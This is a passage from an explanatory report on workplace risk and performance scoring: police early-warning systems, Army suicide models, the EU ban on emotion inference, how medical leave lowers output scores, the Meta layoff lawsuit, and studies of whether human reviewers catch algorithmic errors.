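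The case for counting unproven complaints is that investigators often simply lacked the evidence to prove them. Officers with many such complaints are also more likely to have one sustained, meaning proven, later. Stoddard and colleagues compared officers who had a sustained complaint in the previous five years, about 7% of the force, with an equal number who had the most complaints of any kind. About 3% of the first group and 5% of the second had a sustained complaint afterwards. Jason Van Dyke, the Chicago officer who shot 17-year-old Laquan McDonald sixteen times, had drawn more than 20 civilian allegations since 2000. The Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Good Cop, Bad Cop* places him in the worst 3% of the city's officers. One case cannot validate a method, and that 3% would have included several hundred other officers, but a department that ignored the allegations would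 have missed a real warning.

Weak investigations can also distort what a model learns. Stoddard and colleagues feared that an officer's "clout" might affect whether investigators sustained a complaint, so that a model would partly predict who had influence. To examine this, they compared a model trained on records from before about 2017 with one trained on later records. Around that time, investigators began to sustain more complaints, as body cameras spread and after the city had overhauled its civilian investigation agency. Each model flagged 181 officers whom the other did not. Of those flagged only by the model trained on later records, 22.1% went on to have a sustained complaint, compared with 6.1% of those flagged only by the model trained on earlier records.

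The case against starts with fairness to the individual. A complaint may be mistaken or malicious, and an officer whom investigators never found at fault has no finding to appeal. The statistical pattern also doesn't show that any particular complaint was true. An officer who receives many complaints, for whatever reason, gives investigators more chances to sustain one. Police unions have often won contract terms that limit the use of disciplinary history. Stoddard and colleagues cite a review of 178 union contracts, at least 87 of which had such limits, sometimes requiring departments to destroy records after as little as six months.

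Both arguments are sound, and which one applies should depend on how the flag is used. The department should count unproven complaints if a flag leads to an offer of training or counselling that the officer can refuse without consequence, because an unnecessary offer does little harm and leaving those complaints out would make the list much weaker. It should not count them if a flag can affect promotion, assignments or pay, because it would be penalizing an officer for something it had failed to prove. A promise to use flags supportively is not enough by itself, since a commander who has seen a flag may remember it when choosing someone for a specialist unit.

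Several safeguards would strengthen the case for counting these complaints. The department could remove any complaint that investigators had shown to be false, and keep only those they could not settle. It could let complaints expire, as the two-year count already does. It could show officers the entries behind a flag and, when they dispute one, recalculate the score without it. If the officer no longer passes the threshold, the department would know that the flag depends on a contested allegation. It could also keep flags away from promotion boards and from commanders who did not need them to provide help. Officers would then have less to lose from an unfounded complaint, though they would depend on the department to follow the rules.

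### Whether flags and conversations change conduct

A good prediction helps only if the response to it works, and there is little evidence that existing systems reduce misconduct. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Police Early Intervention System* (2026), researchers from Arizona State University studied more than 2,000 Phoenix officers between 2016 and 2020. They tested the indicators and thresholds the department used to select officers, and found that the indicators had low predictive validity and that problem behaviour did not fall significantly after the system began. A comparison over time could miss a small benefit, but a department that selects officers poorly is unlikely to achieve a large one.

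A statistical model can identify officers at risk of adverse events better than fixed rules can. In one large US department that Russek and Fitzpatrick examined, officers averaged 11 adverse events per 100 over two years. The rate was 29 per 100 among the 1% flagged by fixed rules and 50 among the 1% flagged by a model. A model can combine warning signs, so it can flag an officer who falls just below every threshold in the fixed rules. But Russek and Fitzpatrick found little good evidence on what these systems achieve once departments use them. They also work for the research centre that built Chicago's system.

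Much of the response to an alert depends on the supervisor. In *A Mixed-Methods Study of Early Intervention System Policy, Supervisory Review Practices*, Gullion and Ingram (2024) compared alerts at a large police agency in the south-western United States with the memos supervisors wrote in response, and interviewed supervisors. Characteristics of the officer, the supervisor and the case were all associated with whether the supervisor followed the policy and whether the officer received another alert. Two officers with the same score may therefore be treated differently because they report to different supervisors, and an audit of the software alone would not detect this.

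The most encouraging evidence comes from a randomised trial in Seattle, which Russek and Fitzpatrick also describe. In structured conversations, supervisors asked officers to reflect on their thoughts and actions in a recent encounter with a member of the public. Afterwards the officers were 12% less likely to resolve an incident with an arrest and between 16% and 50% less likely to use force. Stoddard and colleagues add that the fall in force was short-term, measured about six weeks later, and that citizen complaints did not detectably change. The trial shows that supervisors can help officers with decisions on the street, but it does not show that officers will tell them about drinking, depression or a failing marriage.

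### How punishment spoils the data

Michael Schoenbaum of the US National Institute of Mental Health was a principal scientist on STARRS, a large study of suicide risk in the Army. In 2015, when the Army was shrinking, he told Government Executive that if it used a risk algorithm to choose whom to discharge, soldiers would work out which facts raised their scores, and that punitive use would "drive the problem underground". A discharge could also increase the risk of suicide. *How the Army is Unlocking Soldier Suicide*, the article that quotes him, cites research suggesting that suicide was twice as common among veterans whom the military had expelled, for instance over misconduct. Such veterans do not qualify for the psychiatric care that an honourable discharge brings.

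Some soldiers already hide suicidal thoughts on their yearly health questionnaire because they fear for their careers. If a commander could use the answers or the resulting score against them, more soldiers would have reason to hide such thoughts. The model would then be trained on records in which troubled soldiers looked well, and its scores would become less accurate for everyone, including the soldiers the Army wanted to help.

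Police officers cannot conceal a complaint that someone else has filed, so the records in a system like Chicago's are harder to manipulate than a questionnaire. But officers control much of the other data. They can make fewer stops and arrests, work while ill or avoid counselling. Stoddard and colleagues point out that a false belief is enough to cause this. If officers think activity raises their scores, they may do less even though the model gives it only moderate weight. Supervisors and colleagues can also leave minor incidents unrecorded if they expect the consequences to be severe.

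The conversation after a flag has the same problem. Carrie Steiner, a former Chicago officer who became a therapist for police and other emergency workers, told Buckley that supervisors are a source of stress for many officers. She said she would not tell a supervisor anything if they were judging her mental health. Chicago's supervisors had to record an officer's stressors in the action plan, so confiding in one would have created a record that several superiors could read. Steiner thought the system might work where officers already had a good relationship with their supervisors.

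Craig Futterman, a law professor at the University of Chicago, made nearly the opposite criticism, that the department would identify possible patterns of abuse and then refuse to investigate them. According to WTTW News, the system's promoters presented it as a wellness programme partly to reassure officers and to stop the union from challenging it. Futterman's objection was reasonable, because residents whom an officer mistreats also have an interest in having the pattern investigated. The department replied that other bodies already investigate complaints, but those bodies examine one allegation at a time and may overlook the pattern.

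Chicago could meet both objections if it separated the complaints from the score. Investigators could review an officer's whole complaint history and open an inquiry when several allegations were similar. The officer could then answer specific accusations. Investigators would not need the risk score, the action plan or anything the officer had said while asking for help. It would still be difficult to handle cases where an officer admitted a crime while asking for help, so the department should state in advance what a supervisor must report.

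### Keeping help separate from discipline

One remedy is to send flags about health to clinicians, who have professional duties of confidentiality that a police lieutenant does not. REACH VET does this for veterans, while Chicago's draft directive only encouraged its support unit to consult the department's counselling staff. But clinicians cannot retrain an officer in the use of force or fix a bad rota, so a supervisor sometimes needs to know that a change is necessary. With the employee's consent, the clinician can ask the supervisor for the change without disclosing the diagnosis or the score.

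A second remedy is to limit access. An institution can restrict which posts may view a flag, log each person who views it, and delete it after a fixed period. Chicago's draft made the data confidential, but the superintendent, a designated deputy or a court could authorise its release outside the department. Inside the department, the rule was that new commanders should check an officer's earlier flags, so an old flag could shape their first impression of that officer.

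The third remedy is a ban on reusing assessment data for discipline, promotion or selection for redundancy. A ban in an internal policy lasts only until somebody changes the policy. It is stronger in a collective agreement or a law, and stronger still if an appeal reviewer must set aside any decision that used the data in a banned way. The institution must also explain any exceptions before people disclose anything, because they will reasonably feel deceived if they discover one afterwards.

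The US military has written such exceptions down for its clinicians. Under Department of Defense Instruction 6490.08, health-care providers start from the presumption that they will not tell commanders when a service member seeks mental health care. They must do so in certain circumstances, which include:

- a serious risk that the person will harm themselves, harm others or endanger a specific military mission
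- admission to hospital for mental health or substance-misuse treatment
- an acute condition, or its treatment, that impairs the person's ability to do their duties
- entry into a formal substance-misuse treatment programme
- a sensitive post, such as one that involves nuclear weapons
- a mental health evaluation that the commander ordered

Senior providers can approve notifying the commander in other special cases. Even then, the clinician may share only the minimum information necessary, such as the diagnosis, the planned treatment, its effect on duty and how the unit can help. Commanders may share what they learn only with people who have a specific need to know.

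A high risk score is not on this list, so a clinician who receives one has to judge whether the danger is serious before telling a commander. Soldiers who know that their commander will be told of a hospital admission may put off treatment they need, but if clinicians had to keep everything confidential, an armed soldier in immediate danger might stay on duty. The instruction governs only health-care providers, so it would not stop an army from calculating a score from personnel records and sending it straight to a commander.

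### The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work

The European Union has gone further and banned employers from making one kind of assessment. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The legislators doubted that such systems were reliable and worried about the power that employers have over staff, who can seldom refuse a device that their employer wants everyone to wear.

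The European Commission interprets the ban, in guidelines that do not bind the courts, as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice, heartbeat, posture or way of typing. Under this interpretation, the ban does not cover software that infers someone's mood from the words of an email. It also does not cover a camera that detects fatigue in a driver, because the Act treats fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions.

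The Commission interprets the exception narrowly. Medical reasons cover treatment with certified medical devices, and safety reasons cover protecting life and health but not property. General monitoring of stress at work does not qualify. Under the guidelines, for example, a system for detecting burnout or depression in the workplace remains illegal. A hospital in the EU therefore could not give its nurses wristbands that infer emotional exhaustion from their heart rates, even if it intended only to offer them counselling.

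This approach has an advantage over a ban on reuse, since an institution that never makes an inference cannot later use it against anyone. Some employees may miss help they would have welcomed, though the weak evidence for such tools makes that loss smaller. The ban depends on the kind of data, not on what the employer does with the result. A burnout model that uses questionnaires and rotas would fall outside it, although other duties under the Act might apply. The Act does not cover systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes. Police have no such general exemption, so a police force in the EU could not analyse its officers' voices for signs of burnout. Article 5(1)(f) would not prevent the same force from using unproven complaints to score its officers and sending the results to their supervisors.

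## How absence for illness or leave can lower a work score

An employer can penalise illness without holding any health data. If it scores staff on activity, such as sales or lines of code, an employee in hospital adds nothing to her total, and the software records the same zero as for someone who was at work but did nothing. Holland & Hart's *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*, a law firm's note for employers, explains that leave can lower a score even if the software has no record of it, because the absence reduces the figures used to calculate the score.

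### Twelve weeks away in a 26-week period

A company ranks two hypothetical employees on total output over 26 weeks. The first produces 10 units a week when she is working but takes 12 weeks' medical leave. The second produces 9 units a week and takes no leave.

| | Employee who took leave | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks worked | 14 | 26 |
| Total output | 140 | 234 |
| Total output ÷ 26 weeks | 5.4 | 9 |
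| Total output ÷ weeks worked | 10 | 9 |

She ranks far below him on total output but above him on output per week worked. To match his total in the 14 weeks she worked, she would have had to produce 16.7 units a week, two-thirds more than her usual rate.

A much shorter absence would also have put her behind. At 10 units a week she needs 23.4 weeks to reach 234, so any leave longer than 2.6 weeks puts her behind. In general, over a period of *T* weeks, a worker who produces *r* units a week falls behind a slower colleague who produces *s* once her leave exceeds *T* × (1 − *s*/*r*) weeks. People in the same job often work at similar rates, which makes this margin very small. If the colleague produced 9.8 units a week instead of 9, about two and a half days' sick leave would reverse their order.

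### What the correction misses

Holland & Hart advise employers to adjust for protected absences, which the law forbids them to punish. Dividing output by weeks worked makes this adjustment for the first employee, but it counts each week as either fully worked or missed. Suppose she returns from her 12 weeks' leave still weak, produces 5 units a week for four weeks and then 10 a week for the remaining ten. Her 120 units average 8.6 a week, so she ranks below her colleague again. The company could leave out the first weeks after a return, but it would have to decide how many, and people recover at different speeds.

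Dividing by weeks worked does not correct for part-week absences. Someone who spends two days a week in dialysis has still worked in all 26 weeks, so the company would have to divide by hours instead. Neither correction helps an employee who was away when the company introduced a new tool and is then scored on how much she uses it. Her colleagues have had months of practice, so she will probably use it less per hour than they do.

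A disability can lower an employee's score without causing any absence to adjust for. A third employee has a chronic illness, works all 26 weeks and produces 7 units in each. She ranks below the colleague on either measure. Whether her score is fair depends on what she could produce with different hours, better equipment or other adjustments, and on whether the company has provided them. The output data show neither, so somebody has to look into her circumstances.

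Any correction also requires the company to give the software a record of who was away and when. The company can do this and still keep health information out of performance decisions, as it should, because the software needs only the dates of an absence and not the reason for it.

### The lawsuit against Meta

In May 2026, Meta told nearly 8,000 employees, about 10% of its workforce, that they would lose their jobs. Twenty-six current and former employees sued the company anonymously in a federal court in California on 13 July. They allege that Meta used AI systems to help choose whom to dismiss, and that these systems marked people down for being ill, disabled or on leave.

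Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, lists the systems that the plaintiffs say Meta used to score and rank staff:

- Metamate, an assistant built on a large language model
- "second brain" agents trained on employees' own messages and documents
- productivity scores drawn from keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history and email
- dashboards showing how many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, each employee used
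- performance-review tools that used AI

According to the complaint quoted in *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026), many of the resulting scores "by design, cannot be accumulated" by someone on protected leave. One plaintiff alleges that her AI-adoption score fell because the system counted her leave as a gap instead of removing it from the period. If so, Meta made the same error as dividing 140 by 26. Another plaintiff says a manager warned him that taking medical leave would lead to his selection. That would be evidence that a person penalised leave, whatever the software did.

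This mechanism may not apply to every plaintiff. Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* reports that each had taken or sought protected leave, or sought or received a disability adjustment, in the previous 24 months. Leave that someone requested but never took could not have lowered a score.

The plaintiffs bring 21 claims under federal and state law. The federal statutes include the Americans with Disabilities Act, two laws on pregnancy, and the Family and Medical Leave Act, which bars employers from treating protected leave as a "negative factor" in any employment decision. The plaintiffs also cite Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids practices that look neutral but burden one sex or another protected group more heavily, unless they are necessary for the job. Women take more pregnancy and caregiving leave than men,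 so the plaintiffs argue that a score that counts leave as low output disadvantages women. They also cite California's regulations on automated employment decisions, which took effect in October 2025.

Meta denies the allegations and says its decisions "were and are made by people, not AI". Linh Doan, a human resources director at the company, said in a court filing that business leaders had selected people by job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting lines. She added that they had selected none of the plaintiffs because of leave or disability.

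### Judge Orrick's refusal to halt the layoffs

The plaintiffs had signed agreements to take disputes with Meta to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury. They had already begun arbitration and asked the court only to keep them employed until the arbitrators ruled. On 17 July, five days before the first of them were due to leave, Judge William Orrick refused to issue a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that would have stopped Meta from completing the dismissals.

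A court deciding whether to grant such an order considers how strong the claim is, whether the applicant faces harm that a later award could not repair, how the order would affect each side, and the public interest. Orrick found that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions going to the merits" but had not shown that they were likely to win. The two sides' declarations conflicted, and the plaintiffs could not say how Meta had made its choices because, he wrote, "they were not in the rooms where it happened." He therefore made no finding on whether Meta had used AI to select anyone.

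The plaintiffs named five kinds of irreparable harm. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* reports that Orrick held that damages, back pay or similar relief could later make up for four of them: the loss of health insurance, of leave, of unvested shares, and of the chance to undo the layoffs. Barbara Cowan, for the plaintiffs, had told him there was "no do-over" for giving birth or having medical treatment. Meta's lawyer, Erin Connell, replied that the workers would lose only the company's subsidy for their insurance and could keep the coverage, according to Carrier Management (2026). Orrick's conclusion follows from a test of whether money can compensate for a loss. It is less convincing as a view of the workers' welfare, since back pay next year will not help someone who postpones treatment now because she cannot afford the full premium.

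Orrick treated harm to immigration status differently. Four plaintiffs held work visas that Meta sponsored, and they would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. He thought this harm was probably irreparable and ordered Meta to explain by 23 July how and why it had selected those four. He issued no such order for the other 22 plaintiffs, who had the same complaint about the scores.

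The plaintiffs also sought a preliminary injunction to last until the arbitrations ended. Meta argued in August that the arbitrators could grant everything the plaintiffs wanted, and that an injunction would set "a dangerous and unworkable precedent", according to MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026). At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said he was unlikely to grant one. The evidence so far had not persuaded him that the plaintiffs would probably succeed, and he thought arbitration suited their claims better, according to Miller's *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (2026). He had not yet ruled on the injunction, and his comments did not settle whether Meta had discriminated.

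### What the people who decided had in front of them

Amazon earlier defended its warehouse dismissals by saying that its system had issued them without input from supervisors, while Meta defends itself by saying that people made the decisions. An employee cannot learn from either statement how the company treated her absence.

Suppose the company in the example turns its totals into ratings, so that 234 units earns "meets expectations" and 140 earns "below expectations". Months later, a manager has to cut one post. The manager sees the two ratings, but no scores or leave records, and chooses the employee with the lower rating. She would have kept her job if she had not been ill, but the manager can truthfully say that a person made the decision, that the criteria were neutral and that leave never came up.

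Doan listed past performance ratings among the criteria, so the plaintiffs' theory does not require software to have drawn up the final list. CXM's *Meta Says Humans, Not AI, Made Its Layoff Decisions* notes that Meta's sworn filing did not address whether employees' use of AI had affected those ratings. Wiessner reports in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you...* that Meta has denied basing performance reviews on AI usage. Even if that is true, a rating could have fallen because someone on leave wrote less code. A supervisor without software could make the same mistake by comparing how many projects employees finished in a year.

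To find out whether this happened, an employee would need to know what each manager saw, which measures went into the ratings, what period they covered and whether anyone had excluded her leave from that period. She would also need to know whether the manager could have changed the result. Holland & Hart warn that a manager who simply approves a ranking built on flawed data adds little, and research on human review would have to establish how often managers do more than that. Doan's declaration lists the criteria but does not show how Meta calculated a rating.

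### Why employees struggle to prove a tool's role

When an employee loses her job after taking leave, her employer holds nearly all the evidence that could connect the two. The Meta employees lost access to the company's systems on 20 May, nearly two months before they sued, so they could no longer look up even their own dashboards. Their lawyers have publicly asked current and former staff to come forward if they know how Meta used AI in the selection.

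The plaintiffs also cannot establish a pattern from their own cases. Meta had roughly 80,000 employees before the layoffs. Suppose 5,000 of them had recently taken leave. If leave made no difference, about 500 of them would have lost their jobs anyway. If 750 did, Meta would have a disparity to explain. But 26 people who took leave and then lost their jobs are consistent with either figure. The plaintiffs need to know how many people took leave and how many of those Meta selected, and only Meta can count them.

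Even a clear disparity would not prove that a score caused it. People who had taken leave might have been more likely to work in offices or functions that Meta was closing. To rule this out, an expert would have to compare employees with similar jobs and locations, then recalculate their scores without the absences. The expert would need the original data and the formula, which an employer may not have kept.

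Timing makes this harder, because an employee who wants to stop a dismissal has to persuade a judge before discovery, the process in American litigation by which each side can usually compel the other to hand over relevant evidence. Orrick said he had to take Meta at its word because the plaintiffs had nothing to rebut it with. He also wrote that discovery in the arbitrations would be necessary "to test the credibility of Meta's declarants" (Black, 2026, *'Wave of the Future'*), but the employees will have left by then.

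### How arbitration keeps evidence private

Arbitration is a forum in Mark Bovens's sense because an arbitrator can question Meta, judge its conduct and award compensation. Companies say it is faster and cheaper than going to court, and a quick award may be worth more to a dismissed employee than years of litigation. But Meta's agreements require each employee to bring a claim individually, and the hearings are confidential.

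If one plaintiff obtained the formula and showed that it counted leave as low output, the next would still have to prove it again, perhaps to a different arbitrator who reaches the opposite conclusion. Christine Webber, a lawyer for workers who is not involved in the case, told Wiessner that an employee who proves a system discriminates has "no way of sharing that information with other employees". But Meta and its lawyers would know what had come out in every case. Brian Markovitz, an employment lawyer, told Black that arbitrators tend to favour companies that appear before them repeatedly. He also expects the Meta claims to end in confidential outcomes that set little precedent.

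Courts do not always enforce this secrecy, or even the duty to arbitrate. In another former Meta employee's case, a California state judge ruled that the secrecy of Meta's arbitrations was unconscionable and that the results could become public, according to AZA, the law firm that represented him. In January 2026 a state judge refused to let Meta move a former engineer's discrimination suit to arbitration (Kim, 2026, *Meta Can't Arbitrate Suit Alleging Bias Against White Workers*). Job applicants are sometimes in a better position than employees. People who accuse the software vendor Workday of screening them out by race, age and disability can sue it in open court because they never signed an arbitration agreement with it.

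The Meta plaintiffs have also asked for an independent audit of the layoff decisions, and Orrick said they could pursue that request in arbitration. An auditor with access to the original data could exclude the periods of leave, recalculate any scores that Meta used and see whose ranking changed. But if the findings stayed confidential, an employee outside those arbitrations might never learn that the same error had led to her layoff.

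## Whether human decision-makers correct the tool's errors

Meta answered its former employees by saying that people had made the decisions. That is reassuring only if people notice and correct a tool's errors. Researchers have tested whether they do, mostly on decisions about job applicants, borrowers and families reported to child-protection services. None of these people work for the institution that assesses them, but the task resembles a manager's because someone reads a score about a person and decides whether to act on it.

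Decision-makers can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would produce a better result.

### The European Commission's experiment

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's research service on 1,411 human-resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public played the part of applicants. They spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. They also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. The researchers therefore knew how well each applicant worked and how much each repaid.

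They then trained models to predict these results. The "fair" models used an applicant's age, education, income and interview score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Each professional chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. HR professionals earned more if the person they hired solved more sums, and bankers earned what their borrower repaid. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair AI and 477 had advice from a discriminatory one. Those with advice saw the AI's grade for each characteristic and an overall grade for each applicant. The researchers told them which kind of AI they had, and warned users of the discriminatory AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

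The table gives the average result for the applicants whom the professionals chose and for those whom the AI recommended.

| | HR: sums solved | Banking: units repaid on a loan of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen without AI | 59.1 | 109.1 |
| Chosen with the fair AI | 59.9 | 107.2 |
| Recommended by the fair AI | 61.2 | 114.9 |
| Chosen with the discriminatory AI | 59.9 | 109.8 |
| Recommended by the discriminatory AI | 64.8 | 119.8 |

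With or without AI, the professionals did no better than if they had picked applicants at random, although simply following the AI's recommendations would have earned them more.

### How often the professionals followed the advice

The Commission's summaries give different impressions of this result. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that overseers are "just as likely to follow" advice whether or not the AI is fair, which suggests that they approve whatever they see. An earlier EU Policy Lab post (2024) on the same experiment says that they "largely ignored AI advice".

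The full results support the earlier post. Even when the AI made its strongest recommendation, rating one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They followed the fair and the discriminatory AI equally often, but both rates were barely above chance. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues therefore conclude in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

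The professionals ignored most of the discriminatory AI's advice, but they still chose Italian applicants less often when they used it. The change was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when they decided alone. A small, consistent influence can change a group's chances over thousands of choices, even if it alters few individual decisions.

The evidence on gender is less clear. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women. According to the detailed results in the Commission's report, both kinds of AI reduced this preference, and the discriminatory AI reversed it among male professionals. The report's summary and the conference paper say that the discriminatory AI produced a bias against women in general.

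Professionals who had said before the choices began that they favoured a particular nationality or gender tended to choose applicants from that group, and neither AI made this tendency consistently stronger or weaker. German professionals remained biased against Italians even when they used the fair AI.

The professionals had little insight into this. Despite the warning, users of the discriminatory AI rated it as highly for fairness as the other group rated the fair AI. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than the others to have followed it. An employer therefore cannot rely on managers' own accounts to find out whether they defer to a tool.

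The experiment has limits. An HR professional who followed the discriminatory AI would have gained only about 84 cents, so the professionals had little reason to study the grades. The researchers trained the models on the same 528 people whom the professionals then judged, with no separate test group, so the table may overstate the AI's performance. Most importantly, they gave the professionals exactly the same facts about each applicant as the discriminatory AI used. The professionals therefore could not add anything the tool lacked, as a manager who knows the employee may be able to do.

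### What the interviews added

The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with seven of them. Interviewees generally welcomed AI for processing data but were warier of its advice on decisions, and they doubted it could judge soft qualities such as performance in an interview. They believed they were better than AI at weighing how one fact about a person affects another. But Gaudeul and colleagues point out that the models could also combine facts in complex ways, which the on-screen explanations had hidden by grading each characteristic separately.

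Most interviewees did not know whether their employer had an organised way to prevent discrimination by AI. When fairness conflicted with company policy, they tended to side with the company. One banker asked whose perspective they were supposed to take, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." A manager with this attitude might override a welfare tool that disrupts the rota and accept one that helps cut staff costs, regardless of which is more accurate.

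Interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Without feedback, a person may override a tool for years and never learn whether those overrides were a good idea. The interviews involved few people, all volunteers, so they suggest reasons for the experiment's results but don't show how common those reasons are.

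### Ben Green's case against human oversight

Many governments rely on human review to make algorithms acceptable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents that call for such review. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

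Green argues that none of these approaches reliably catches errors. An institution can escape a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each result without examining it. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. London police judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. American judges have made the opposite mistake by frequently overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

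Policies that demand meaningful review do not define it, but Green finds that they commonly require the reviewer to be able to disagree with the algorithm, to understand how it works and to consider all the relevant information. Most judges can already disagree with algorithms, but they still override them badly. Explanations are meant to help reviewers understand an algorithm, but in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more. Considering all the relevant information is also difficult, because people tend to give more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises, often without realising it. For example, a supervisor who sees a nurse's burnout score may think harder about her exhaustion and less about her childcare.

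These failures stem from a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. Institutions usually adopt a tool because it performs better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, even though judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

Green also objects that such policies let an institution answer concerns about a tool's accuracy or bias by promising that a person will check it. The promise makes the tool acceptable, although the person cannot reliably do the checking. If something goes wrong, the institution and the vendor can blame that person. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was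 wrong 96% of the time. Green holds that the chief and the vendors bore more of the responsibility because they had chosen to put such a system into use.

He concludes that if a tool needs frequent overrides to be safe, the institution should improve it or stop using it. He also argues that before adopting a tool, a public agency should have to publish evidence that the tool suits the decision and that the proposed human review works, and then obtain public approval. EDPS (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, partly agrees, warning that adding a person does not by itself ensure better outcomes and should not be a way to deflect accountability.

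### Experts doing their own work

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to be careful. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found nine studies that reported the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. Other studies gave experts work that was not part of their job, for example by asking medical students to label articles by topic.

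All four studies that found no automation bias had experts do tasks that matched their real work, as did three others that found much weaker evidence of it than the rest. Because this pattern comes from comparing different studies, something other than expertise may explain it. But it suggests that Green's evidence overstates how readily professionals defer to a machine on familiar problems.

A line manager, however, may not be an expert in what the tool assesses. The nurse's manager knows how to run a ward but may know little about burnout. Burnout scores are also often predictions, and Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when predicting the future than when they can check a present fact.

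The best evidence that people can catch a tool's errors in real work comes from a technical fault in a risk-scoring tool used by the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, hotline staff have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a call. The fault caused some of the underlying data to appear as zero, so for a time the tool displayed some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the scores staff had seen with those the tool should have shown.

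Call workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong. This held even for the highest scores, where workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They could hear what the caller said and look up the family's records themselves, so a score based on missing data might contradict what they heard or read.

Green mentions this study as an exception and cites other research in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. The study is limited because most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and the corrected score was itself only an estimate of the danger to a child. The call workers might have had more trouble with an error built into the model, such as the omission of sexual trauma from the first version of REACH VET, because nothing in an individual file would have looked wrong.

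### Field evidence from 2025 and 2026

In a later trial, *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested whether a similar score improved results for the people concerned. Child-protection teams in an American county could consult the score for a random selection of 4,681 cases. The teams had about five members and did not have to look at the score or follow it. They consulted it in at least 73% of decisions where it was available.

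Children whose family's score was visible to the teams had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group. These teams made better choices about which families to investigate, especially in complicated cases, without investigating more families overall or simply choosing those with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that having the family's history in a single number left them more time to discuss the current allegation and what had changed at home.

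Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the score would have done alone. This estimate is less certain because they had to simulate the algorithm's decisions, since letting it decide real cases would have been neither legal nor practical. The teams may have done better because the score predicted which children were at risk, while the teams could also consider which children an investigation would help. The same distinction matters in the Army's SAFEGUARD trials.

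Recruiters in Denmark also corrected part of a tool's bias. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, examined 58,765 candidate searches at Jobindex, a recruitment company where one of them works. For each search method, they divided the rate at which it selected women by the rate at which it selected men, so that 1 means equal treatment. The AI's top recommendations scored 0.70. Recruiters who ignored the AI and searched on their own scored 0.81, and those who looked at its list before searching scored 0.85.

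When recruiters picked candidates from the AI's list, their choices scored 0.79, so they removed some but not all of the AI's bias. Recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the type of job, which may explain part of the difference between the groups. Equal treatment of men and women also does not show that the recruiters found the best candidates.

These results are more encouraging than the Commission's, most likely because the child-protection teams knew the caller's allegation, which the score did not use, while the professionals in the Commission's experiment had no further information. A supervisor who talks to a flagged employee is in a similar position to the child-protection teams, while an executive who uses a list of ratings to choose whom to dismiss is closer to the professionals in the experiment.

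A more accurate tool can also make people less attentive, which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua describes as recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". Kaya and Bogers cite his experiment, in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when they had a better one.

Advice from language models may be even harder to check. Kaya and Bogers mention research that found that biased job recommendations from such models can alter and limit people's decisions. When a model condenses an employee's file into a few paragraphs, the supervisor may spot a false statement but will not notice an omission without reading the file. For example, the summary could accurately report six late arrivals but omit the hospital appointments that caused them.

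### Why an override rate proves little

Some regulators treat frequent disagreement with the algorithm as a sign that human review is genuine. Green notes that, under guidance from European data protection authorities and the UK Information Commissioner's Office, a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. An institution might therefore cite its override rate as proof that its managers think for themselves.

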